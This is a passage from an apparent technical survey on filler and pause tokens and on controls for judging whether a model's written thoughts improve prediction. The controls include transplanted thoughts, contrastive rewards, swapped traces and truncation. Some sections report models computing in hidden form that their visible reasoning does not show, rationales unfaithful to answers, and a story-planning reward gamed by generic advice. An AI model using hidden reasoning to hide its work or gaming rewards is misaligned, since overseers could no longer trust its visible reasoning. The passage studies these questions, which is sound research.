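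Goyal and colleagues suspected that ordinary models had never learned to use filler tokens. They pretrained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus, after inserting pause tokens at random places in the text. The pauses made up about 10 percent of each sequence, and the models didn't have to predict them. The team then fine-tuned and tested the models on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses before the answer, and reported the better of the two results.

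With pauses in both stages, the larger model beat a standard one on eight tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and 8 points on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. When only fine-tuning included pauses, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, and GSM8K got worse. (The pause-token figures that Zelikman and colleagues compared with Quiet-STaR fit this weaker version.)

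To check whether pretraining with pauses had simply produced a better model, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned and tested a pause-pretrained model without pauses. It clearly beat the standard model on only two tasks, so most of the gains depended on the extra positions at test time. In text prediction, the pauses helped on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, but HellaSwag, where it scores several possible endings, was the only task without a gain.

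Pfau and colleagues looked for a task that a model could solve with filler but not without it. In 3SUM, the model gets a list of digit groups and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because the digits in each position add up to 10, which leaves zero when the carry is dropped. Each filler dot can add one pair of groups, and in the next layer it can check whether a third group completes the sum. A small model with four layers reached 100 percent accuracy on lists of 12 groups with filler. Without filler it reached 66 percent, close to chance, even with five times as many training steps. On an easier task of matching pairs, accuracy was 78.7 percent with no intermediate tokens, 93.6 percent with filler and 95.1 percent with written reasoning steps.

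Filler can in principle replace most of a written chain of thought, but the model learned to use it only from unusual data. Half of its training examples contained written steps that could all be worked out in parallel. When it was trained on filler examples alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71 percent on lists of 14. When the written steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning, the skill did not transfer to filler in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected integer addition to be too simple for filler to help large models.

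### Off-the-shelf models since 2025

That expectation turned out to be wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems immediately, after ten worked examples. In one condition the numbers from 1 to 100 or 300 stood between the problem and the answer, and in another the prompt repeated the problem several times. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2 to 51.0 percent. The effects were often larger on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations:

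| Model | No filler (%) | Counting to 100 (%) | Problem shown ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |

The older GPT models gained nothing, in line with the earlier tests. Greenblatt found the first measurable benefit, from repeats, in Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, so the ability had gone unnoticed for some time. For Gemini 3 Pro, counting lowered the arithmetic score by 21 points but raised the score on the competition problems by 7, so relying on a single kind of filler is risky. Perhaps the extra numbers interfered with the arithmetic.

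*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) extended the finding to two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It used dots, counting or the alphabet as filler, with five worked examples that also contained filler. The table gives accuracy without filler and with filler at a length that worked well.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
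| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Chain of equations | Each value follows from the previous one | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

The biggest gains came on the chain of equations, which is serial but has few enough steps to fit into about 60 layers. The same model, DeepSeek V3, gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so the gain depends heavily on the task. Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, levelled off and then declined at very long lengths. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the extra positions have to process the question.

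Filler tokens can make some answers worse even when average accuracy rises. On the sum of two facts, filler turned about 9 percent of DeepSeek's answers from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so it must also have turned roughly 6 percent from right to wrong.

Smaller models show weaker and less regular effects. Jang and colleagues gave models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters between 16 and 8,192 filler tokens. With spaces as filler, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 65.0 to 67.5 percent, while Gemma-3-4B lost between 2 and 3 points and Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed. The smallest model, SmolLM2, improved from 42.7 to 53.0 percent on science questions. They take this as evidence that small models benefit most from extra computing space, but Gemma-3-4B, which got worse on MMLU, is the second smallest in the group. On multiple-choice questions,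 filler could also help by weakening a bias towards one letter. Their headline gain of 12.4 points is the best of many combinations of model, token and length, so chance probably inflated it.

They also followed one model, OLMo-2-13B, through its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on the science questions. The line breaks began to help slightly only late in pretraining, and their advantage during instruction tuning was about one point. A filler test on an early checkpoint could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to whether extra computation is useful.

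### Is the gain really computation?

Filler might help because it makes the prompt look like one where a correct answer is expected. A reader of Greenblatt's post raised this objection, and Greenblatt tested it on the competition problems. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8 percent when the prompt announced filler but included none, hardly better than the 45.2 percent it scored with neither the announcement nor the filler. It scored 50.4 percent with unexplained filler and 51.1 percent with both filler and an explanation. Describing the numbers as "distractor tokens" also gave 51.1 percent. In this test, the gain came from the tokens rather than the announcement. The same check would be useful for thoughts in text prediction, since the instructions that accompany them can have their own effects.

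Brauer and colleagues paired questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact to retrieve. While the model answered one question, they replaced its stored attention data at the filler positions with data from the other question. With 100 dots, this moved the other question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and in 13 percent of pairs the model gave that answer. The hidden states at the dots therefore contain information about the specific question, and the model's answer depends partly on that information.

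They also used the logit lens, which translates hidden states directly into token probabilities. On the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared at the dots in successive layers, much as they do at a single position without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This supports the account of filler as extra width, although the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

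Other results are harder to explain by extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. One analysis, on multiplication without worked examples, blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. The model still did better than without filler. Those positions had no access to the numbers in the question, so they can't have helped by computing with those numbers. The paper suggests that filler may instead redistribute attention or shift positions in a helpful way. It also cites Shi and colleagues (2025), who reproduced gains of this kind by adjusting the network's activations directly.

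The type and order of filler also mattered, which should not happen if the effect depended only on the number of extra token positions. On multiplication, the types that did the most harm without examples tended to help most with five or ten examples, and vice versa. When the task was counting variables in code, animal names worked better than Fibonacci numbers. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the advantage of animal names alone, but the opposite order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

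Filler is therefore an imperfect measure of extra computation, even when it helps. Some of its benefit comes from hidden computation on the question, at least in the models Brauer and colleagues studied. Some can also come from how a particular sequence of tokens changes the model's state, which is closer to a prompt effect.

### When filler does harm

A filler baseline can also be too low, which makes thoughts look more helpful than they are. Suppose a continuation's average log-probability is −2.00 nats per token with nothing before it, −2.20 after dots and −2.05 after a thought. The thought beats filler by 0.15 nats per token but is 0.05 worse than no thought at all. Reports of a gain over filler should therefore include the no-thought score.

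In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets of tasks in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of inputs and outputs and applies it to a new input. Direct answers were on average 5.1 points more accurate than answers after a chain of thought. The team suspected that one cause was the distance the written reasoning put between the examples and the answer.

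To test this, they asked six models to write dummy text before answering. The models either recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets or counted down from 50, 100, 200 or 400, producing about 150 to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. Moving the real reasoning in front of the examples, so that nothing separated the examples from the answer, improved accuracy substantially but not to the level of direct answers. On two datasets, MiniARC and COGS, dummy text did better than real reasoning. The distance between the examples and the answer therefore explains part of the loss, and the rest seems to come from bad reasoning.

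The models had to generate these dummy texts themselves, unlike the inserted dots. On COGS, some models refused to count down from 200 or 400, so the countdown results there are unreliable. Reciting a sonnet also requires the model to recall each next line, which may leave less capacity for the question. Inserting the filler directly avoids both problems.

Text prediction should also be sensitive to distance. A continuation normally follows its context immediately, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and any inserted text separates the two. If dots and thoughts hurt prediction equally by doing this, the effect cancels out in the gain over filler. But a thought that ends by repeating the last few words of the context would undo some of the harm, and so would do better than dots even if it contained no prediction of the continuation.

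Filler can also lower accuracy because the input is unfamiliar. With more than 1,024 spaces, most of the models that Jang and colleagues tested eventually fell to around the 25 percent expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B fell to that level on the science questions with 2,048 spaces, while Qwen2.5-14B still had its full accuracy at that length. Baherwani and colleagues found a more abrupt failure in Qwen3.5-397B, which solved 90.6 percent of their multiplication problems without filler. Adding lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced this to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. This failure would be less severe under likelihood scoring, since the true text replaces the model's own output, but the first tokens of the continuation would still get low probabilities.

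### Dots, random text or learned tokens

Dots carry almost no information, but long runs of them are rare in ordinary text and may suggest an omission or a table of contents. Counting sequences follow a predictable pattern and let the model tell positions apart, though the numbers can interfere with arithmetic. The choice of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5 on competition problems, where accuracy was 51 percent with either counting or 300 words of *lorem ipsum* dummy text, and 50 percent with dots. Brauer and colleagues also found that dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the task of adding a number to a fact. When they scrambled the counting or alphabet sequences, accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower.

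This last result bears on the use of random text as a control. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used random text to study worked examples in prompts. Examples make a prompt five to eight times longer, so Ovcharov replaced them with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's hidden state moved. In the per-model figures for the 12 models, random text accounted for between 11 percent (Qwen3 32B) and 79 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the movement that real examples caused. Without this control, one might have attributed all of that movement to the examples' content.

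Ovcharov also notes that the main weakness of random text is that it differs from real examples in predictability, vocabulary and syntax as well as in meaning. A thought would probably beat random text in part because it is fluent English. Unrelated but fluent prose of the same length removes this advantage, but its topic may distract the scorer.

Repeating the context is another option. It uses familiar text, adds no new information, and lets the model process the beginning again after processing the end. In Greenblatt's tests, repeats were more reliable than counting, especially for weaker models. They may work less well for predicting a document, though, because a passage that appears twice in a row can lead the model to predict a third copy, which would lower the probability of the real continuation.

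A learned pause token has no prior meaning that could distort the model's predictions, so it comes closest to adding only computation. But it needs training, and its effect depends on how well that training went. Without training, a sensible approach is to try several kinds of filler at several lengths, select the best on one set of texts and report its score on another. Selecting and reporting on the same texts would inflate the filler's score, as it did the best result of Jang and colleagues.

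### Filler trained under the same objective

Comparing a trained model's thoughts with untrained filler is unfair, because the model has learned to use its thoughts but not the dots. Such training can make a large difference. Pause tokens did little for a standard model but helped on eight of nine tasks when the model had been trained with them from pretraining onward.

A fairer comparison is with a second model that starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same text, with learned filler tokens in place of the thoughts. How to train it depends on the method. With a log-probability reward, the model has no thoughts to choose between because the filler is fixed, so training reduces to fine-tuning on the continuation with filler in the context, which is easy to run.

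RLP has no such fine-tuning part, so training would not change the model if fixed filler replaced its thoughts. A trained filler control for RLP therefore needs a different objective, such as next-token prediction on the text after the filler. This trains the control directly on the text, an advantage that RLP's own model doesn't have, so the result would be even more convincing if the thoughts still led to better predictions.

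The short mathematical answers that Kwiatkowski and colleagues studied would suit this test. On MATH, their Llama model did better with thoughts of about 300 tokens than after fine-tuning without thoughts. If a model fine-tuned with 300 pause tokens predicted the answers just as well as the model with thoughts, the words in the thoughts would have added no benefit beyond that of extra computation the model was trained to use.

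If trained filler failed to help, the result would be harder to interpret, because the training may be at fault. Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM model reached only 71 percent accuracy when trained on filler alone, although the same architecture could solve the task perfectly with filler after better training. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. Neither method produced a filler benefit that lasted at test time, even though reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences about which filler to write. Pretraining with pauses has the best record so far, but few researchers can afford to pretrain a model just to run a control. Trained filler gives a lower bound on what extra computation can do, usually a tighter one than untrained dots give.

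### What a gain over filler shows

If a thought beats several kinds of filler of the same length, including trained filler, the scorer is very likely using something in the thought's words, and the extra positions alone are not a good explanation for the whole gain. This conclusion applies only to the scorer and kind of text tested, because models differ so much in how they respond to filler.

Comparing the gain from a thought with the gain from dots tells us little about how much of the thought's benefit comes from extra computation. If a thought gains 0.30 nats over no thought and dots gain 0.10, computation does not necessarily account for a third of the benefit, because the model may use the positions of a thought quite differently from those of the dots. It might do more hidden computation during a thought, because the words give it intermediate results to work with, or less, because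 it can read the conclusion from the text.

Equal performance with chain of thought and filler is also ambiguous. The words in the chain of thought may be superfluous, or they may contain both useful steps and errors that cancel each other out. The filler may also have helped by acting as a prompt rather than by allowing extra computation. Blocking the filler positions from attending to the context, as Baherwani and colleagues did, can help distinguish between these two effects of filler.

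Outperforming filler tokens isn't evidence of reasoning either, because leaked text would also outperform dots by a wide margin, and a generic cue such as Ranard's sentence about sums might too.

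## Transplanted thoughts and the detection of generic prompts

A gain over filler can still come from a generic cue, such as Ranard's sentence about sums. Researchers can test for this by moving thoughts between texts.

### Swapping the thought or the continuation

To transplant a thought, researchers replace the model's thought about a text with a donor, a thought the model wrote for another text. They keep the context, continuation, instruction and markers the same and match the number of tokens as closely as possible. Alternatively, they keep the context and the thought and score the continuation of another text.

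Suppose a continuation scores −2.30 nats per token with no thought, −2.10 with a thought transplanted from another text and −2.00 with its own thought. Its own thought raises the score by 0.30, but the transplanted thought raises it by 0.20 without containing anything about this text, so only 0.10 of the gain is specific to the text. The 0.20 may not all be a prompt effect, because the transplanted thought also gives the scoring model extra positions for computation. If the continuation scored −2.25 after dots of the same length, extra computation might account for about 0.05 of the 0.20.

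A single transplant can mislead if the donor thought is an unusually good or bad prompt, so it helps to score both thoughts on both texts. In this invented example, each text is a context with its real continuation.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| No thought | −2.30 | −1.90 |
| Thought written for A | −2.00 | −1.85 |
| Thought written for B | −2.10 | −1.65 |

On text A, the right thought beats the wrong one by 0.10. But thought A gains 0.30 on its own text and only 0.05 on text B, so by that comparison 0.25 of its gain is specific. The two figures differ because thought B is a good general prompt, gaining 0.20 even on text A. Averaging over the whole table removes this difference:

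specific gain = ½ × [(A on A) + (B on B) − (A on B) − (B on A)] = 0.15

The no-thought scores cancel out of this formula, so a badly chosen baseline can't distort the result. The cancellation also means the result doesn't show whether the thoughts help at all, so researchers need to report the no-thought scores too, as they do with filler.

Swapping only the continuation creates a stranger document, because the context of one story leads into a chapter of another. The foreign chapter must also be scored without the thought, since it may be easier to predict than the true one. The test then measures whether the thought raises the probability of the true continuation more than that of others. Generic advice should raise the probability of both, while a confident prediction should raise that of the true continuation and may lower that of the others.

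### Choosing a donor

Suppose the text is a paper on superconductors. A random donor thought might be about a court case, and the paper's own thought would improve prediction more just by mentioning superconductors. The specific gain then includes the effect of topic and vocabulary as well as any reasoning. A donor from another superconductor paper shares the topic and much of the vocabulary, and one from earlier in the same paper also shares the notation. The gain that remains with these donors is closer to the effect of inference about this particular passage.

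A donor thought written for a later passage in the same document had the target continuation in its context and may repeat it, so only thoughts for earlier passages avoid this problem. Thoughts for neighbouring passages can also make some of the same correct predictions, which makes real inference look generic in the control.

*Thought Branches* (2025) uses an even closer donor. A reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers then moved the opening of its reasoning to the same question without the hint. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the transplant measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. In text prediction, one could delete a sentence from the context, let the model write a thought, and insert this thought into the full context. If such thoughts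 score consistently lower than those written from the full context, the original thoughts were drawing on the deleted sentence.

Transplanted thoughts can also make a model less accurate. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) studied a model whose thoughts are small blocks of numbers instead of text. They measured its accuracy on mathematical word problems with different thoughts in place, before and after a final stage of training on its own successful thoughts.

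| Thought in place | Before final stage (%) | After final stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| Mean thought | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| None | 40.6 | 39.3 |
| Another question's | 5.9 | 21.6 |

Giving the model another question's thought lowers its accuracy far below the no-thought baseline, presumably because the model often works towards the other question's answer. If this were the only control, the specific gain before the final stage would be 49.4 points, more than three times the total gain over no thought. The mean thought, which can't point to any one question, keeps almost half of the gain over no thought. Using another question's thought as the control therefore exaggerates the specific gain and hides a generic one.

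The direction of the trend also depends on the choice of control. In the final stage, the specific gain shrinks from 49.4 to 37.5 points when measured against another question's thought, but grows from 7.9 to 11.8 points when measured against the mean thought. The final stage made the model's own thoughts more useful, but it also made thoughts from other questions much less harmful.

Misleading donors may be even more of a problem in likelihood scoring. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning but left the reasoning open, so the model could still correct itself. A scorer has no chance to do this because the true continuation follows the donor immediately. Like harmful filler, a donor that scores below the no-thought baseline makes the real thought look more useful than it is.

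### The best single instruction

There is no obvious way to average written thoughts, but a fixed instruction can serve a similar purpose to an average. Researchers collect candidates such as "Continue in the same style and notation", and may add the most general sentences from the trained model's own thoughts. They choose the candidate that most improves prediction on training texts and insert it in place of the thought on new texts. Since the instruction is the same for every text, it can't contain an inference about any of them. Any gain it produces is therefore a prompt effect, apart from what the extra positions contribute.

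Comparing thoughts with the best single instruction avoids the topic conflict that a random donor creates. If thoughts improve prediction by 0.30 nats per token and the best instruction improves it by 0.20, at most 0.10 nats of the gain depends on having a different thought for each text. The true figure could be lower, because a better search might find a better instruction. A model could also use one stock thought for news and another for proofs, which a single instruction would only partly match. Allowing one instruction per genre would account for this.

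Experiments on question answering suggest that a prompt can have a large effect. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), an automatic search found one good prompt for each of two tasks, CodeIO (reasoning about programs) and HoVer-hard (checking claims against several documents), using an untrained model.

| | CodeIO (%) | HoVer-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| Untrained model with the best prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
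| Reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Best prompt, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |

The prompt alone gives 40 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning on CodeIO and 44 percent on HoVer-hard. Starting training with that prompt brings no further benefit, perhaps because training teaches the model what the prompt would have supplied.

Even much shorter cues can improve a model's performance. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin its response with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain from that training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

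These cues change what the model writes next, so part of their benefit may come from improving its written reasoning. A scorer writes nothing after the cue, so the same cue might not help it much.

### Rewarding plans for the next chapter

Generic thoughts became a practical problem in story writing. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* introduced VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement), which trains a model to plan the next chapter of a book. The data come from 30 books published in or after 2024, with 22 used for training (1,004 examples), four for validation and four for testing.

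The model reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the real chapter with and without the plan. The improvement is the percentage by which the plan lowers perplexity:

I = 100 × [1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it]

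A plan earns no reward if I is below 0.05, a reward of 0.5 if I is at least 0.05 but below 1, 0.9 if it is at least 1 but below 2, and the full reward of 1 if it is 2 or more. These effects are small. A 2 percent fall in perplexity is a gain of about 0.02 nats per token, or 40 nats over a chapter of 2,000 tokens, so a remark about style could earn a high reward by helping slightly with each word.

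The frozen scorer can't learn from the training books, so the gain must come through the plan, though not necessarily from anything specific to the chapter. On the test books, trained plans lowered perplexity by an average of 0.60 percent (historical fiction) to 1.68 percent (science fiction), compared with changes of −0.33 and 0.68 percent for untrained plans. Gurung and Lapata didn't transplant plans between books, so these figures could include a considerable prompt effect.

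People who work in creative writing also compared chapters that a model wrote with trained plans, untrained plans or no plan. Based on about 20 judgements per pair of methods, the estimated probability that a reader would prefer a chapter written from a trained plan was 76.5 percent against no plan and 64.7 percent against an untrained plan. The advantage over no plan was large for creativity (81.2 percent) and language (80.0 percent) but almost absent for plot (52.9 percent). One would expect this pattern from good general writing advice, but the sample was small, and the plot result could also reflect the fact that the synopsis already supplied much of the plot.

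Across 60 comparisons, the perplexity improvement correlated at 0.33 with the readers' preferences. That supports using likelihood as a rough measure of quality, but generic advice can improve a chapter too, so the correlation doesn't show which kind of help the plans gave.

### Subtracting the gain on another book

The successor paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, reports that training with VR-CLI led to repetitive plans full of generic writing advice, such as that the chapter is interesting. Its authors added a swapped continuation to the reward:

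R = I(S, c, p) − γ × I(S, c′, p)

Here S is the story information, p the plan, c the real next chapter and c′ a random chapter from another book. The weight γ was always 0.5. The second term measures how much the plan improves the scorer's prediction of c′ when c′ follows the original book's story information. c′ is the same for all plans in a group, but the term differs from plan to plan, so it doesn't cancel out in training as a shared no-thought score would.

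The plans had a type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number) of 0.046 after training with the original reward and 0.136 with the contrastive reward, about three times as high. The ratio for the reasoning before the plan rose only from 0.072 to 0.087.

These figures fit the account of generic advice, but they measure repetition rather than relevance. A plan could avoid repetition and still be generic, while one printed plan from the original method names the right characters and events but repeats the phrase "the chapter ends with" many times. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer.

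The contrastive score has a similar ambiguity, as three invented plans show.

| Plan | Improvement on the real chapter (%) | Improvement on the foreign chapter (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General writing advice | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Names and setting only | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct prediction of events | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Since γ is only 0.5, general advice keeps half its reward. A plan can also earn reward by making the foreign chapter less likely, possibly just by repeating the names of the book's characters.

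On the test books, the contrastive score was 0.067 for the untrained model and 0.666 after reinforcement learning. LiteReason, the paper's main method, which replaces some written reasoning with numerical vectors, reached 0.478. The paper reports only the combined score. Plans that lower perplexity by 1.33 percent on every chapter, whichever book it comes from, could also produce a score of 0.666, since the score subtracts half of that reduction. The printed examples make this case unlikely, but reporting the two terms separately would show whether it occurred. The tables also give no contrastive score for a model trained with the original reward, so they don't show how much the new term improved the score.

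Readers preferred chapters from the model trained by reinforcement learning with the contrastive reward, followed by those from LiteReason and, after a gap, the other methods. Each pair of methods again had only 20 comparisons, and none involved plans from a model trained with the original reward. The human results therefore support the training as a whole, but they can't establish whether readers benefit from the contrastive term.

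The new term does seem to make plans more specific, but a plan can be specific without containing an inference. In the printed example from the contrastive model, the reasoning cites the synopsis, in which an officer tells Louise that John Paul has accused her, and concludes that the officer will reveal the accusation. This conclusion would help predict the real chapter and no other, even though it only restates the context. A useful control would be to repeat the synopsis in place of the plan. If the trained plan did no better, its advantage would come from repeating information already in the scorer's context.

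Foreign chapters from the same book would be a stricter test, because the names and setting would no longer distinguish the real chapter. The authors mention this option but warn that using it in the reward might discourage the model from stating true facts about shared characters. That problem wouldn't arise if researchers used the same-book chapters only to evaluate a finished model.

### Swaps with a known chance level

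A contrastive score of 0.666 is hard to judge because nobody knows what score a useless plan should get. Swaps are easier to interpret when the set of possible answers is fixed. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models on artificial examples with eight hidden states. Each example has a written rationale and a claim that follows from its state. In most versions, an additional classifier learned to identify the claim from the model's activations over the rationale.

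The classifier in the main trained versions was 100 percent accurate with correct pairs. The shuffled-pairing test then assigned each rationale a random claim. With eight equally likely claims, accuracy should fall to 12.5 percent, and the main trained versions scored between 10.2 and 12.9 percent.

The test can't establish Ananthula and Kumarappan's conclusion that the classifier reads the content of the rationale rather than memorising surface patterns. A classifier that had memorised which stock phrases go with claim 5 would still answer 5 whenever those phrases appeared, and the random claim would be 5 one time in eight. Any method that has no access to the random claim scores 12.5 percent on average. In the larger run, a model trained without the classifier also generated every claim correctly, although its activations over the rationale revealed almost nothing about the claim. Under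 shuffling, its accuracy in generating claims was 12.9 percent, the same as for the other versions. The test is a good check for leakage, since accuracy would stay above chance if the assigned claim reached the model.

Swapping the input is more informative than swapping the label. Brauer and colleagues had a second language model guess the answer to each question from a list of the 50 tokens that the hidden states at filler dots most strongly favoured. Its first guess was right for 74.6 percent of 350 questions. When each question received the list from another question of the same type, with the same filler, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. If the second model had succeeded by guessing common answers, it would have done equally well with the wrong lists, so the original lists must have contained information about their own questions.

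Text prediction can also have a known chance level. With eight texts on the same topic, an experimenter can score each continuation, in its own context, with all eight thoughts and count how often its own thought gives the highest score. If one thought is such a good general prompt that it gives the highest score for every continuation, it will be the right one exactly once, so a pure prompt effect gives 12.5 percent. A result well above this shows that the thoughts contain something specific to their texts, though shared names or a restated context could be enough. The percentage doesn't measure the size of the gain, so it should be reported with the scores in nats.

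### Training on swapped traces

Some researchers swap the reasoning before training, which changes what the experiment tests. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models were trained on solutions alone, and others also on traces, the step-by-step records of A\*, a standard search algorithm. For another group, the team shuffled the traces so that each maze came with its correct solution but the trace from a different maze.

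The table gives the percentage of correct paths after training on 500,000 examples. Each model trained on one of two kinds of maze, and the last column shows results on cave-like mazes, which none of them had trained on.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Same kind of maze (%) | Cave-like mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
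| Searchformer-style | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes far better. When they solved a maze, the trace they wrote first was never a valid search of it. Further reinforcement learning raised the Wilson model trained on swapped traces to 99.5 percent, though its traces were still invalid. The Wilson model trained on correct traces scored 89.6 percent.

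Training on swapped traces shows that a model can learn to do without relevant traces, not that the content of reasoning never matters. Over half a million examples, the model can learn that the trace is unrelated to the solution. It can then solve the maze from the description and use the trace positions for hidden computation, much like trained filler. A model trained on correct traces may have learned to read the path from the trace, and might fail completely if given a trace from another maze at test time. Transplanting a trace in this way tests whether an existing model depends on the content of its traces.

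Results with partly swapped data fit this explanation. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. In a mixed dataset, the model can't learn when to rely on a trace.

The comparison with solutions alone doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation either. Swapped traces also give the model many more training tokens about grids and coordinates, which might teach it something useful about mazes in general. Training a model with filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

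Ananthula and Kumarappan found a similar separation when they trained a model on explanations of computer code that deliberately didn't match the programs. The model learned to label the programs' running times without a relevant explanation. Given a sorting program, it correctly labelled the running time as growing with the square of the input's length, but its explanation described adding up a list in a single pass.

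For a likelihood method, the equivalent would be to train a second model to predict continuations after thoughts from other texts. If it performed as well as a model trained the same way with the right thoughts, relevant thoughts wouldn't be necessary to reach that performance through training. The model trained with the right thoughts could still depend on them, but only a transplant at test time would show whether it does.

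Valmeekam and colleagues suggest viewing traces as prompt augmentations, which are additions to a prompt that make a correct solution more likely and needn't mean anything to a human reader. They propose that the model learns to choose a suitable addition for each task. The fixed-instruction test should detect an addition that is the same for every task, but one tailored to each task may lose its effect when transplanted, just as a useful inference would.

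## Truncated and shuffled thoughts

A transplant replaces the whole thought, so it can't show which part of the original produced the gain or whether the order of its steps mattered. Truncation tests the parts by removing the end of the thought. Shuffling changes only the order of the words.

### Truncation curves

A truncation curve plots the likelihood gain against the fraction of the thought kept. To produce it, researchers cut the thought after each sentence, add the closing marker and score the real continuation. Models generate text from left to right, so no word before the cut depends on anything after it, and each shortened thought is what the scoring model would have received if generation had stopped there.

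The three invented thoughts below each gain 0.30 nats per token in full.

| Part of the thought kept | Thought A | Thought B | Thought C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The 0.02 in the top row comes from the markers around an empty thought.

Thought A's curve is nearly flat after the first quarter, so the opening alone is enough for the scorer. The opening might be a cue such as "This is a formal physics paper", or it might already contain a correct prediction. Testing the same opening on other texts would distinguish the two, because only a cue would also help with those texts.

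One would expect steps that build on one another to produce a steady rise like thought B's. But each extra sentence also adds topical vocabulary and more positions for computation. Replacing the removed part with dots keeps the number of positions constant. Another check is to score portions of equal length from different places. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) does this with the first, middle, last and randomly chosen parts of a model's reasoning. If the middle of thought B helps just as much without the beginning, the gain doesn't depend on the steps building on one another.

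Almost all of thought C's gain comes from its last sentence. Such a sentence often states a conclusion or drafts the continuation, for example "The next paragraph will report that the resistance vanished at 40 kelvin". If this sentence gains 0.29 on its own, the scorer does not need the rest, but the writer may have needed the earlier steps to produce it. One can test this by cutting the thought earlier, having the writer finish it again and scoring the result. If the new endings are just as good, the removed steps contributed little.

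The conclusion sometimes appears well before the end of a chain of thought. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) therefore separates correct early answers to mathematics problems by whether the answer already appears in the visible part of the reasoning. A continuation has no single answer to look for, but researchers could mark where the thought first uses a name or phrase that occurs in the continuation but not in the context.

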